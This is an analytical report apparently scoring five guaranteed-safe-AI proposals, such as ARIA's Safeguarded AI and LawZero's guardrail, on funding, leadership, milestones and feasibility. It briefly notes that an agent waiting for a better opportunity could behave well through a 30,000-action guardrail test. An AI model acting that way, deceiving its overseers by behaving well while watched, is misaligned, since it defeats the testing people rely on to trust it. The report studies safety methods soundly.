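When Bengio launched LawZero, he said its first aim was to demonstrate the method so that donors, governments or AI companies would pay for a version as large as the leading models. This aim has no date or numerical target. Anyone who can follow the mathematics can check LawZero's formal safety argument, and a mistake in it would count as a clear failure. But the argument is about what training converges to, and the hard part of proposal D is how far a real network still is from that point.

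A test of the hard part isn't difficult to design. Testers could carry out 30,000 actions that the guardrail rated as having less than a one in 10,000 chance of harm, and count the harms. If there were none, the rule of three would support the rating. A company with many AI agents could collect that many minor actions in a few days, so feedback on small, frequent harms such as deleted files could be very fast. The test also needs to measure how many useful actions the guardrail allowed, because a guardrail could easily pass the first part by blocking every dangerous action and nearly every useful one.

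This would still be little evidence about catastrophes, because an agent that was waiting for a better opportunity could behave well through all 30,000 actions.

The challenge problems in *Provably safe systems* are invitations to other researchers, so they don't commit Tegmark and Omohundro to anything. The problems have no deadline, and nobody is assigned to judge the solutions. However, some of the devices the paper proposes would be easy to test. If a chip is supposed to work only inside a fixed area, an outsider can take it elsewhere and try to run it.

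A public prize would turn this into a milestone. The developers would publish the design, hand out chips and offer an enforceable reward to anyone who got one working outside its area, so they would lose money if their proof failed. The size of the prize would matter, because an unclaimed £1,000 reward is almost no evidence of what a government laboratory with an electron microscope could do.

Proposal B could use a similar bet. The bet might be that by the end of 2029, an electricity company with at least 100,000 customers will have let an AI controller run part of its grid for 90 days, relying on a risk bound that an outside engineer has rechecked. The bet would be lost if the funder cancelled the work. The result would show whether anyone was prepared to depend on the bound, but 90 days is far too short to show that the bound was true.

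### Scores for the five proposals

| Proposal | Fast feedback | Testable milestones |
|---|---|---|
| A. Verified software and hardware | 3 | 3 |
| B. Gatekeeper for one physical system | 2 | 1 |
| C. Provably compliant hardware and software | 1 | 1 |
| D. Learned model that bounds harm | 2 | 1 |
| E. General agent in the open world | 0 | 0 |

Proposal A scores 3 for feedback because checking a proof takes hours at most and ARIA's teams face an attack every eight weeks. A score of 4 would require tests in realistic use that expose most errors within days. The proposal's milestones also score 3 because outsiders can check the published proofs, which include much of the hard part, but ARIA approves the targets and decides whether a project has succeeded.

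B scores 2 for feedback. Simulations and test rigs can expose many errors within months, but the rare failures a gatekeeper is meant to prevent could take decades to appear. B would also have scored 2 for milestones in 2024, when the controller target had criteria and separate teams to set the benchmarks. ARIA later cancelled that work, and nobody is now working towards a dated test, so B scores 1 for milestones.

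C scores 1 for feedback. Attackers could test a prototype chip within weeks, but correcting a flaw means making a new chip. Gaps in a worldwide standard might be discovered only when somebody exploited them. C also scores 1 for milestones, because several of the devices have an obvious pass-or-fail test but nobody has organised it.

D scores 2 for feedback because a guardrail can make thousands of predictions about minor harms that can soon be checked. It scores 1 for milestones because outsiders can check the theorems but have no published test of the trained system.

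E scores 0 on both features. A mistake in the climate agent's world model could take decades to show up, and by then the agent might have changed the climate. Researchers working on parts of E plan to produce papers, languages and tools, but none of their plans includes a test that a general agent could pass or fail.

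## Is there stable funding, leadership and a committed user?

A controller that a grid operator would trust may take longer to develop than any single grant lasts. Its developers need funding beyond the next stage, a goal that stays the same if the director changes, and eventually an organisation that will use the result. ARIA's programme has the fullest public record on funding, leadership and users. Within about two years of starting work, ARIA had cancelled an £18m grant, dropped its second round of physical applications, changed the programme's director and chosen a new field.

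### From gatekeepers to cybersecurity

Dalrymple's 2024 plan for Safeguarded AI had three technical areas. The first, "scaffolding", would develop languages and software for writing world models, specifications and proofs. The second, machine learning, would train AI to use them. The third, applications, would find organisations with a physical process to run and would prepare gatekeepers for them.

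ARIA backed the programme with £59m. It set aside £14.2m for the scaffolding's software platform and interfaces, enough for three to six teams, according to Innovate UK Business Connect. Another £18m, nearly a third of the total, was for machine learning and would go to a single nonprofit with strong governance and security. Nine teams started on physical applications in 2025.

ARIA never awarded the £18m grant. It had offered to pay up to five teams for three and a half months while they wrote full proposals. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, an interview published on 28 November 2025, Dalrymple says that when applications were about to close, he told Ammann, then his deputy, and ARIA's chief technology officer that he would more likely than not choose nobody. The technology officer asked why they didn't stop the competition immediately. Dalrymple hadn't realised this was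 an option, but he quickly agreed, as did the chief executive.

His reason was the speed of AI progress. Every frontier model of the previous 12 months had been more capable than he expected, and measurements by the evaluator METR showed the same trend. A specialist team would have spent its grant teaching AI systems skills that general-purpose models seemed likely to acquire anyway. ARIA moved the £18m into the tools so that they would be ready for the next generation of models.

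ARIA then dropped the second phase of physical applications, for a different reason. It had wanted to demonstrate a safer way of giving people access to powerful AI than a general-purpose chatbot. The plan assumed that companies might not make AI with dangerous uses openly available, so a gatekeeper could offer some of the benefits without the danger. ARIA now considers that assumption false, which means a gatekeeper would have to compete with products that anyone can already use.

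Ammann (2026) published the new plan on 20 May and says another reason for the change is that a timely international consensus on gatekeepers has become less likely. A large part of the original purpose was to persuade governments and companies to deploy powerful AI only through gatekeepers. The new plan is instead to make society harder to attack, which is useful even if nobody agrees to restrict anything.

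Ammann's £20m call for cybersecurity projects came out on the same day. ARIA expected to fund three to six teams, and that figure still appears in its *Funding opportunities* for later applicants. It is now backing eight projects with £22m, an average of £2.75m each. Its article about them is dated 29 October 2026 in *All Insights*.

The published sums are hard to reconcile. The £14.2m for the platform, the £18m moved into tools and the £22m for cybersecurity add up to £54.2m. That would leave £4.8m of the £59m for the 22 theory projects and the nine physical teams, or about £155,000 each, before any other costs. This looks low, so perhaps ARIA spent some of the £18m elsewhere or the programme now costs more than £59m.

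The programme ends in late 2027. According to Ammann, its tools are fully funded until then, but nobody has yet arranged for their upkeep afterwards. Her plan lists maintenance, documentation and governance among the open questions.

### Good management, or a goal out of reach?

ARPA-style agencies are meant to stop projects that no longer make sense, and ARIA presents its change of course as an example of this. A sceptic could say instead that ARIA promised a gatekeeper for something like a power grid, found it too hard and retreated to software, where HACMS had succeeded a decade earlier.

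Both could be true, since a good manager also gives up on an impossible goal. For anyone judging ARIA as a funder, the difference hardly matters. It matters a great deal for proposal B, the gatekeeper for one physical system, which is either waiting for better tools or has no future. The two readings predict different things:

| What to watch | If ARIA was only managing well | If the gatekeeper was out of reach |
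|---|---|---|
| Physical applications | ARIA or another funder returns to them once the tools work on software | They stay on a list of future possibilities |
| General-purpose AI | It learns to produce certificates for physical controllers, as the £18m team would have tried to do | It races ahead on software and makes little progress on controllers |
| The nine physical teams | Some win extensions, and their industrial partners start to pay | They finish with models and reports that nobody puts to use |

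The cancelled grant fits the favourable reading quite well, because ARIA stopped before spending the £18m and kept the money in the programme. Its bet on general-purpose models has also succeeded for software, where Claude wrote 180 million lines of machine-checked proof within a year of the interview. There is no comparable result for physical controllers, whose certificates have mostly covered a few variables.

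Dalrymple said he would probably have chosen nobody, and he attributes this to the falling value of the work. A director who had received weak proposals might have made the same decision, so his remark is consistent with both explanations.

Faster AI progress is a less convincing reason to drop the physical applications. If AI is ahead of schedule, a verified grid controller should arrive sooner, which would justify postponing the second phase but not cancelling it. ARIA's better argument, made by Dalrymple, is that AI may change society sooner than he had assumed, so the programme needs results sooner, and feedback is much faster in information technology. A grid operator would have had less than two years to test and adopt a gatekeeper before the programme ended. On this account, the goal would take too long for ARIA, which is less serious than being impossible but still a bad sign for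 B.

No team appears to have tried to build the full gatekeeper and failed, so the technical claim is still untested. The political claim looks weaker, because Ammann herself now doubts that agreement will come in time. Her doubt counts against proposals C and E more than B, because a grid operator can install a gatekeeper without anyone else's consent. C needs a worldwide standard, and E's guarantee for general agents does little good if most companies deploy agents without one.

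The clearest evidence would be another call for physical applications. Ammann leaves open whether AI's progress will justify a further call in 2027. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of a call for physical applications is 50 per cent if ARIA was only managing well and 10 per cent if the gatekeeper was out of reach. Such a call would then multiply the odds in favour of good management by 0.5/0.1, or 5. If no call came, the odds that the sceptic is right would rise by a factor of only 0.9/0.5, or 1.8, because ARIA might have run out of time or money. A call would therefore support B more strongly than the lack of one would count against B.

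ARIA also said it might extend the projects of a few physical teams that had made exceptional progress. An extension would be weaker evidence than a new call, because it could pay for more modelling without bringing a gatekeeper closer to use.

### Who is in charge?

Ammann succeeded Dalrymple as director in early 2026, when his fixed term was nearly up, and Dalrymple became the programme's technical adviser. ARIA said she had effectively been running the programme alongside him. The teams building the tools kept their contracts, funding and objectives. The handover was smooth, though ARIA had already changed the programme's direction by then.

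Kathleen Fisher became ARIA's chief executive in February 2026. She had led HACMS at DARPA, so she knows from experience what verified software can do against attackers. It is unclear from the timing whether the programme turned to cybersecurity to please her. Her predecessor, Ilan Gur, approved the cancellation of the machine-learning grant, but ARIA had already chosen Fisher when Dalrymple, in the November interview, proposed a verified firewall as the first demonstration and cited HACMS in support.

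Dalrymple's argument for the firewall does not depend on Fisher. Power grids, water systems and air traffic control once sent signals over dedicated wires and now often use the internet, while AI is enabling more people to attack them. Times Higher Education's *Former Darpa official named new Aria chief executive* raised the possibility that Fisher's background would push ARIA towards defence. ARIA had said when it announced her appointment that its mission and way of funding research would stay the same.

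It is unclear who directs Safeguarded AI now. In mid-October 2026, the programme's published team list still named Ammann as Programme Director. By 2 December the list no longer included Ammann or any director, only Agustín Martínez Suñé as Science and Technology Lead, two people in programme support, and Dalrymple as adviser. ARIA doesn't appear to have announced a departure or a successor. The page with the team list still carries the notice of Ammann's appointment, and on 2 December ARIA's *Opportunity seeds* still had a tab for "Nora's portfolio" of small grants. The omission may be an editing slip, or it may reflect a change that ARIA has yet to announce.

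If the post is vacant, ARIA's normal recruitment would not fill it until May 2027, when ARIA says its next group of directors starts, about seven months before the programme ends. ARIA could move faster by promoting from within, as it did with Ammann, who held Martínez Suñé's present post before she became director. The eight cybersecurity teams have their funding either way, so a vacancy would matter more for decisions still to come, such as whether to return to physical systems and who should look after the tools after 2027.

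ARIA has also lost its founding chair, Matt Clifford, who resigned in September 2026 after an MP raised a possible conflict of interest over his new job at Anthropic (Times Higher Education, *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role*, 2026). He agreed to stay until 6 November while the government looked for a replacement (The Next Web, *Matt Clifford quits as ARIA chair over his Anthropic job*). A chair doesn't run individual programmes, so the direct effect is probably small. But Safeguarded AI will need an advocate if it asks for money beyond 2027, and most of the people who approved the original plan have moved on.

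### Money from elsewhere

LawZero, which is developing proposal D's learned guardrail, launched with about $30m from philanthropic donors and may have raised more since. That was enough to fund a serious research group, but far too little to train a model as large as the leading ones.

A British government grant gives LawZero a second kind of funder. Griffin (2026), in *UK AI Safety Institute Awards £27M to 60 Alignment Research Teams*, lists LawZero's Scientist AI among the winners of a competition with more than 800 applicants. The average award was £450,000. An award of that size would be useful to LawZero mainly as a sign that expert reviewers took the idea seriously.

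LawZero depends heavily on Bengio. He worked out much of its theory with his co-authors, and his reputation presumably helps attract donors. Several of those co-authors could continue the mathematics without him, but raising the money for a frontier-sized model would be much harder.

Proposal A, verified software and hardware, has the widest range of funders. Harmonic, a company whose AI writes proofs in Lean, raised $120m in November 2025, roughly one and a half times the budget of ARIA's programme. Most of Harmonic's early work was in mathematics, so only part of that money helps to verify software. Theorem, which concentrates on software, had announced only about $6m by early 2026, but it has since worked with Anthropic on the 123 open-source libraries. Investors can leave quickly, and a company that earns more from another product may stop selling proofs, though the proofs and tools it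 has already published would still be available.

Large technology companies also fund this work themselves. Byron Cook leads a group at AWS, Amazon's cloud business, that uses formal methods on the company's own systems. He and Fisher discuss such uses, and ways to protect critical infrastructure against attacks by AI, in The Cognitive Revolution's *The Great Security Update*. This funding is more secure than a research grant as long as the verified software prevents problems for the company.

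Some public money for secure hardware goes to CHERI, a processor design in which every reference to memory carries its own limits. If a program tries to read or write outside them, the processor stops it. UKRI's *£21 million backing for technology to stop cyberattackers* describes awards of almost £15m to three companies that will put CHERI into products, and £6.1m to five projects that will make software and tools for it.

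Nobody seems to be paying for proposal C's worldwide system of hardware that requires a proof before it runs a program. CHERI looks like a step towards it, because the hardware enforces a rule whether or not the program is written to follow it. But a CHERI processor doesn't require a proof, and it can't distinguish a program that is designing a vaccine from one that is designing a virus. Proposal E is also only partly funded. ARIA's theory projects could provide a language for describing an open-ended world, but their funding doesn't cover building an agent that works safely in it.

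### Has anyone promised to use the results?

A company shows commitment when it pays, lends its engineers and data, or agrees in advance to rely on the guarantee if the system passes certain tests. Relying on the guarantee is the strongest commitment because the company has something to lose if the guarantee is wrong. Giving researchers an hour-long interview shows interest but not commitment.

| Proposal | Interest so far | Commitment so far |
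|---|---|---|
| A. Verified software and hardware | Companies, governments and open-source projects | Some companies already use verified components, but no outside user has publicly committed to the products of ARIA's eight projects |
| B. Gatekeeper for one physical system | Pharmaceutical companies and other possible industrial users | Partners are helping to develop tools, but no operator has agreed to rely on a proved bound |
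| C. Provably compliant hardware and software | Chip companies are adopting related protections such as CHERI | None for a system that requires proofs |
| D. Learned model that bounds harm | Donors and the British government support the research | No AI company has said that it will put the guardrail in front of its agents |
| E. General agent in the open world | Companies want capable general agents | None has made a proved bound on harm a condition of using them |

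For A, the gap between existing users and ARIA's future products may be fairly easy to close. ARIA judged applicants partly on how they would bring their work into large-scale use, through a company, a partnership or "upstreaming" (getting an existing open-source project to accept the new code). This is sensible, but it leaves developers to find the users. For example, one project aims to protect code on millions of Android devices, and its success will depend partly on whether that code's maintainers want the result.

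Maintainers may hesitate to adopt verified code because changing it can break the proof, which a person or an AI system would then have to repair. They might also be slow to accept code with proofs that none of them can read, although they could rely on a small proof checker instead of reading the proofs. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* argues that more advanced AI could remove many, but not all, of the practical barriers to verified software.

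ARIA also hopes to attract AI companies as users. In the 2025 interview, Dalrymple suggests that they could train their models on ARIA's tools, because a model that has to prove its code correct in every case can't succeed with code that only passes the tests. This would give the companies better models, which would make the tools more valuable. Anthropic has since shown how well AI can write proofs, but it used Lean and Rocq, which already existed. To attract AI companies, ARIA's tools will have to do something the established ones can't, most likely prove properties of systems that combine software, physics and chance.

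For B, the most likely users are companies with expensive planning problems. ARIA originally looked for organisations that would use its gatekeeper in energy networks, clinical trials or telecommunications. The start-up HASH is still working with industrial partners on pharmaceutical supply chains. These may be a better place to start than the grid, because people have some time to correct a bad plan for next month's deliveries. Companies can also find out whether a planning tool gives useful advice before they let it make decisions. But managers who still check every plan themselves are using the tool without relying on its guarantee.

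Regulators could create demand for any of the five proposals. An electricity regulator, for example, might accept a proved bound in place of other evidence of safety, which would give operators a reason to pay for one. Ammann gives the example of a regulator that accepts a company's safety case, and points out that the regulator would need good reason to believe the proof is about the company's product and not some other system. Her programme has funded work on such questions, but no regulator appears to have offered to accept a proved bound in this way.

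User demand isn't one of the seven features on the scale, so it doesn't affect the scores, but it can quickly change a programme's prospects. If one electricity company agreed to pay for a gatekeeper, that would do more for B's funding than several more research grants.

### Scores for the five proposals

| Proposal | Secure funding | Stable leadership |
|---|---|---|
| A. Verified software and hardware | 3 | 3 |
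| B. Gatekeeper for one physical system | 1 | 1 |
| C. Provably compliant hardware and software | 0 | 0 |
| D. Learned model that bounds harm | 2 | 2 |
| E. General agent in the open world | 0 | 0 |

A scores 3 for funding because governments, investors and technology companies all pay for it, and the work would continue if any one of them stopped. It doesn't score 4 because verified replacements for large, ageing systems will probably need more money than anyone has committed. It also scores 3 for leadership. Many companies and universities have the expertise, and several generations of researchers have pursued the goal, but it isn't clear who is leading ARIA's part of the work.

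B scores 1 for funding. ARIA paid for the first phase of physical applications and is still paying for tools that B could use, but it cancelled the next phase and no other funder has replaced it. B also scores 1 for leadership. Dalrymple and Martínez Suñé are still at ARIA, so it still has the expertise, but a physical gatekeeper is now a lower priority for the programme and nobody is publicly in charge of building one.

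D scores 2 on both features. LawZero has several donors, which is better than one, but they have paid for research, not for the large model the proposal needs. Bengio is a capable leader and the organisation depends heavily on him, which almost exactly matches the anchor for a 2.

C and E score 0 on both. People are paying for chips and modelling languages that would help, but nobody is funding or leading either proposal as a whole.

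## Scoring the five proposals

Proposal A, verified software and hardware, scores 3 on all seven features, and no other proposal scores above 2 on any of them. All the scores are judgements. Where informed people differ, the table gives their range in brackets.

| Feature | A. Verified software and hardware | B. Gatekeeper for one physical system | C. Provably compliant hardware and software | D. Learned model that bounds harm | E. General agent in the open world |
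|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environment can be modelled | 3 | 2 (1–3) | 1 (0–2) | 1 (0–2) | 0 (0–1) |
| Safety can be stated | 3 | 2 (1–3) | 2 (1–3) | 1 | 0 |
| Proof methods are mature | 3 (3–4) | 2 | 2 | 1 (0–2) | 1 |
| Feedback is fast | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Milestones are testable | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Funding is secure | 3 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Leadership is stable | 3 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

The scores given as ranges are all in the top three rows, which cover questions such as whether anyone can model a power grid. People can disagree about those questions even when they agree on what a funder has paid for.

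The scores of 0 and 1 have these reasons:

- **B:** No dated test, no funder for the next stage and nobody publicly in charge.
- **C:** Surroundings that are hard to describe, slow fixes for flawed chips, no organised tests, and no funder or leader for the whole.
- **D:** No evidence that the network holds a good enough theory of the world or reading of "harm", no bound on its error after finite training, and no published test.
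- **E:** No list of what the agent might affect, no formal specification, proofs only for small artificial worlds, very slow feedback, and no test, funder or leader.

Better prediction alone would not raise D's score for modelling. *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026) reviews work on the safety of learned world models and concludes that accurate predictions don't establish safety. Errors can also enter through the model's observations, its memory or the way a planner uses its predictions, and they can persist through later updates.

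### Three ways to combine the scores

The plain average treats the features as interchangeable, so good funding can offset the lack of a proof method. D benefits most. LawZero's donors and Bengio's leadership raise its average to 1.4, just behind B's 1.6, although neither can replace the missing bound.

Weakest-link scoring rates a programme by its lowest score on any essential feature. A safety guarantee needs a world model, a specification, a proof method and money. Slow feedback, vague milestones and a change of director make success less likely but don't rule it out, so they don't affect this score.

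The third method multiplies the chances of meeting each need. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a programme has five independent needs and a 0.8 chance of meeting each one. Its chance of meeting them all is

0.8^5 ≈ 0.33

If the chance for one need drops to 0.2, the result is

0.8^4 × 0.2 ≈ 0.08

A team in this position may prefer to work on what it already does well. But raising the other four chances to 0.95 gives only

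0.95^4 × 0.2 ≈ 0.16

Repairing the weak need brings the chance back to 0.33, with no improvement anywhere else.

Mars missions give a real example of how much perfecting one part of a system would help. Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* notes that about half of them have failed, and cites an analysis in which software accounts for about 20 per cent of the failure risk. On those figures, flawless software would have reduced the failure rate from 50 per cent to about 40.

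For the five proposals, the product treats scores of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 as chances of 5, 20, 50, 80 and 95 per cent. This conversion is also invented, so the results in the last column are for comparing proposals, not forecasts. Like weakest-link scoring, the product uses only the four needs.

| Proposal | Plain average | Weakest link | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Verified software and hardware | 3.0 | 3 | 41% |
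| B. Gatekeeper for one physical system | 1.6 | 1 | 2.5% |
| C. Provably compliant hardware and software | 1.0 | 0 | 0.25% |
| D. Learned model that bounds harm | 1.4 | 1 | 0.4% |
| E. General agent in the open world | 0.1 | 0 | 0.0025% |

A ranks first by all three methods, and E ranks last or joint last. B and D have nearly the same average and tie on their weakest link, but B's product is about six times D's. B has middling scores for modelling, specification and proof, while D has low scores for all three. B stays ahead of D however the scores are converted to probabilities, as long as higher scores get higher probabilities.

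The order of C and D is much less certain. If a score of 0 stood for 10 per cent instead of 5, C would rise to 0.5 per cent and pass D. Leaving out funding would put C well ahead, at 5 per cent against D's 0.8 per cent. C's technology is arguably closer to providing a guarantee, but nobody is paying to put it together.

The product is probably the most useful of the three methods for a guarantee. It penalises a missing part heavily and, unlike weakest-link scoring, distinguishes a proposal with one weakness from one with several. However, it assumes that the needs are independent.

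### When needs succeed or fail together

Several needs may depend on the same thing, such as how good AI becomes at technical work. Suppose there is an even chance that AI improves a lot. If it does, each of the five needs has a 0.95 chance, and if it doesn't, each has a 0.65 chance. Every need still has a 0.8 chance overall, but the chance of meeting all five is now

(0.95^5 + 0.65^5) / 2 ≈ 0.44

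This is higher than 0.33 because the five needs tend to succeed or fail together. If they always did, the chance would be 0.8.

A programme can't be more likely to succeed than it is to meet its least likely need. If that need has a 0.2 chance of being met, the programme has at most a 0.2 chance of succeeding, however closely the other needs are correlated with it. The programme's chance equals 0.2 only if meeting that need guarantees that it meets all the others.

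D probably gains most if its needs are correlated. A much more accurate network could improve D's model of the world, its readings of "harm" and its estimates of its own error all at once. If D always met those three needs together or not at all, its chance would rise from 0.4 per cent to 10 per cent, enough to overtake B unless B's needs were also linked. B's needs are probably less closely linked, since measuring a grid does little to help decide whose power to cut.

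Meeting one need can also make another less likely to be met, which makes the true chance of meeting them all lower than the product of their separate chances. Faster AI progress makes B's certificates easier to find, but it also contributed to ARIA's decision to drop the next round of physical applications. If two needs each have a 50% chance of being met, a programme meets both a quarter of the time when they are independent, and never when meeting one always means missing the other. B is somewhere between those cases.

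### Raising one score at a time

To find what most threatens a proposal, raise one of its scores by a point and see how much the product improves. (The average is no help here, because an extra point adds the same amount wherever it goes.)

For A, another point on any of the four needs takes the product from 41 to 49 per cent, so no feature stands out.

B's weakest feature is funding. One more point there would raise B from 2.5 to about 6 per cent, while a point for modelling, specification or proof would raise it only to 4 per cent. A single funder could provide the money with one decision, but modelling, specification and proof would each still score 2. Modelling looks the hardest of the three to improve. A regulator could settle much of the specification, and simplifying the grid to a few variables could help with the proof, but engineers would still have to find out how the grid behaves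 in rare emergencies.

Funding is also the main threat to C. One more point for funding would quadruple C's product, from 0.25 to 1 per cent, while one more for modelling would raise it to about 0.6 per cent. Like funding, leadership scores 0, but a funder would presumably appoint someone to lead the work.

D has a three-way tie between modelling, specification and proof. Giving the guardrail a narrower job, such as checking software patches, would help more with modelling and specification than with proof. *Beliefs about formal methods and AI safety* calls proving things about neural networks a nonstarter, and points to a 2024 attempt in which each doubling of the network's width multiplied the computation needed by nearly eight, even on a toy problem. Proof is therefore the need most likely to limit D, unless LawZero finds a way to bound the network's error without analysing the whole network.

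Modelling, specification and funding tie at 0 for E. Modelling has to come first, because the specification depends on it and money alone won't produce a list of everything that matters.

### Modelling, users or the speed of AI?

The common view is that world models and specifications are the parts of guaranteed-safe AI most likely to fail. Dickson argued in 2024 that AI would help much more with proofs than with either, and the huge machine-checked proofs of 2026 fit that prediction. But a programme can also fail because nobody wants to use its results, or because AI progress overtakes it.

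We can test the common view by comparing how much each proposal would gain from perfect scores for both modelling and specification with how much it would gain from a perfect score for funding alone.

| Proposal | Now | With a 4 for modelling and a 4 for specification | With a 4 for funding |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 41% | 58% | 49% |
| B | 2.5% | 9% | 12% |
| C | 0.25% | 2.3% | 4.8% |
| D | 0.4% | 9% | 0.8% |
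| E | 0.0025% | 0.9% | 0.05% |

The common view fits D and E, which money would barely help. For B and C, secure funding would help more than a perfect world model and a perfect specification together. The difference for B is small enough that another way of converting scores to chances could reverse it. The difference for C is larger, but it depends heavily on what chance a score of 0 represents.

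The fate of ARIA's physical-world plan is better evidence than these invented percentages. When ARIA dropped the second phase because of AI progress, no team had reported that its world model didn't work, and the common modelling language was unfinished. According to Azimuth's *Safeguarded AI (Part 2)* (2025), the mathematician David Jaz Myers was supposed to integrate the many formalisms the theory teams had designed, which would have been "a huge job", but Dalrymple changed the plan first.

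So the plan was overtaken before anyone had fully tested its modelling. The modelling may still be partly to blame, because work that takes many years is more likely to be overtaken. If a trustworthy grid model had taken six months, ARIA might have had a working gatekeeper before it changed course.

Faster AI progress could also make a guarantee obsolete. Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* aims the approach at systems more capable than those that could significantly help someone cause large-scale harm, but not capable enough to discover and exploit new physical principles by computation alone. If AI passes through that range before the gatekeepers are ready, they will be too late for the job she intends. One commenter on her article thinks most of the plan works only with AI so good that the plan would no longer matter.

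Rapid progress has mostly helped proposal A. In *Provably Safe AI* (2024), Goldhaber and Omohundro advised researchers to prepare for future AI tools instead of putting large efforts into building systems with the tools then available. They thought that in two years a tool might produce a verified implementation in an afternoon. Their timing was good, at least for small programs with clear specifications. Their hopeful scenario, in which a specialised model appeared in 2025 and the world's software vulnerabilities rapidly disappeared, has not happened.

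A lack of users threatens proposal A more than weak modelling does. *Toward Practical Deductive Verification* (2025) reports interviews with 30 people who prove programs correct in industry and universities. Deductive verification works in selected projects but still isn't mainstream. The interviewees described familiar obstacles, such as the expertise that proofs demand, and less studied ones, such as maintaining proofs. World models and specifications work best for software, so weak models can hardly be the main reason for the slow uptake.

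AI has since reduced the need for expertise, and can both write and repair proofs. In the comments on *Provably Safe AI*, Omohundro argues that programmers don't need to learn formal verification, only to realise that it matters and ask an AI to do it. But he suspects the big shift won't come until AI has caused disasters. Another commenter worries more about upgrading physical infrastructure, and estimates that the whole agenda would take at least five to ten years of work on the scale of the Manhattan Project.

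*Beliefs about formal methods and AI safety* suggests that people who work on AI security could be important users. One researcher who studies how to control AI systems told its author that their survival plan relied heavily on SSH, the remote-login program, and asked for help making sure it wasn't broken. SSH is also an example target in ARIA's cybersecurity contest, so teams could build something that meets this demand.

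If finding a committed user were a fifth need with an even chance of being met, A's product would fall from 41 to 20 per cent. That is a larger drop than from losing a point for modelling, which would reduce the product to 26 per cent.

### A supporter's scores and a critic's scores

Suppose a strong supporter takes the top of every range in the table of scores and a strong critic takes the bottom.

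| Proposal | Supporter's average | Critic's average | Supporter's product | Critic's product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.1 | 3.0 | 49% | 41% |
| B | 1.9 | 1.3 | 6.4% | 0.4% |
| C | 1.3 | 0.7 | 1% | 0.025% |
| D | 1.7 | 1.1 | 2.5% | 0.025% |
| E | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.01% | 0.0025% |

The supporter would give A a 4 for proof methods. In a talk that shares its title, *Provably Safe AI*, with the earlier article, Tegmark (2025) reports a 96 per cent success rate in automatic verification. His team is applying the approach to the messaging app Signal, which would be a much harder test than short programming exercises.

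A supporter of B would argue that a grid model can be cautious without being exact, and that a good backup controller simplifies the specification. Ammann considers electrical grids and supply chains a good fit for the approach, and thinks more fields have the necessary science than people expect. On this view, B deserves a 3 for both modelling and specification.

The supporter would also give D a 2 for both modelling and proof, based on the work in *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* on learned models with measurable errors. The same work might raise E to a 1 for modelling. The supporter's higher scores for C rely on narrow rules such as Omohundro's list of permitted DNA sequences. Tegmark conjectures that the share of a neural network's knowledge that people can extract as ordinary code grows as the network becomes more intelligent. If he is right,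 replacing networks with verified programs would become easier as AI improves, which would help C. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds expects machine learning to keep outperforming explicit software at the tasks it does best, which would leave the most valuable systems without a proof.

Much of the critic's case also comes from Hatfield-Dodds. In a comment on Ammann's article, he calls it "risible" to claim that cautious models can be both sound and useful, or that people will specify and verify non-trivial safety properties. He asks for a demonstration project instead of more papers. Another commenter thought it unfair to call the approach vaporware less than a year after *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* came out. That defence was reasonable then but is weaker now, because B still has no working gatekeeper.

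Another of his complaints is harder to answer. Supporters tend to discuss well-understood, closed domains when they argue that guarantees are feasible, but near-future AI in general when they argue that guarantees are important. In terms of the five proposals, they use A and B to show that the approach works and E to show why it matters, but a high score for A is not evidence that E will succeed.

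The critic lowers A's score only slightly, because the critics also like verified software. Hatfield-Dodds broadly favours using AI to write it, and Dickson wants the work to continue. But Hatfield-Dodds disputes that better software security amounts to an AI safety agenda. Other commenters reply that better security would make a powerful model harder to steal. This disagreement is about how much A would achieve if it succeeded, which none of the seven features measures.

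Some people who are very worried about AI also expect little from E. *Are you saying we need provably safe AI?*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, answers no. It says a literal proof that a superintelligent system will be good is probably impossible even in principle, which is close to Fetzer's objection.

The supporter and the critic both rank A first, B second and E last. The supporter's product for A is about eight times the product for B, and the critic's is about 100 times. Their products for B differ only because they give different scores for whether anyone can model a physical system such as a grid well enough, and whether anyone can state what safety means for it.

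The score for modelling C's physical devices also matters, and two of the people involved have bet on a simple case of this problem. One project that Goldhaber and Omohundro propose is a mechanical lock with a proof that nobody can pick it. Hatfield-Dodds called this "a beautifully compact crux" and bet $10,000 against Goldhaber's $1,000 that it wouldn't happen. Goldhaber needs a formally verified design and at least three matching locks by the end of 2026. Experts then have until the end of 2027 to pick one.

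At those odds, Goldhaber breaks even if his chance of winning is one in 11, or about 9 per cent. He later put that chance below 10 per cent, because he had expected at least one relevant project to start within six months and none had. The bet also showed how hard it is to specify even a simple device. Commenters asked whether a custom-built machine would count as a pick, or an electronic key that adjusts its own shape. Hatfield-Dodds will win if no verified locks exist by the end of December, but if nobody has tried to make one, his win will be only weak evidence that nobody could.
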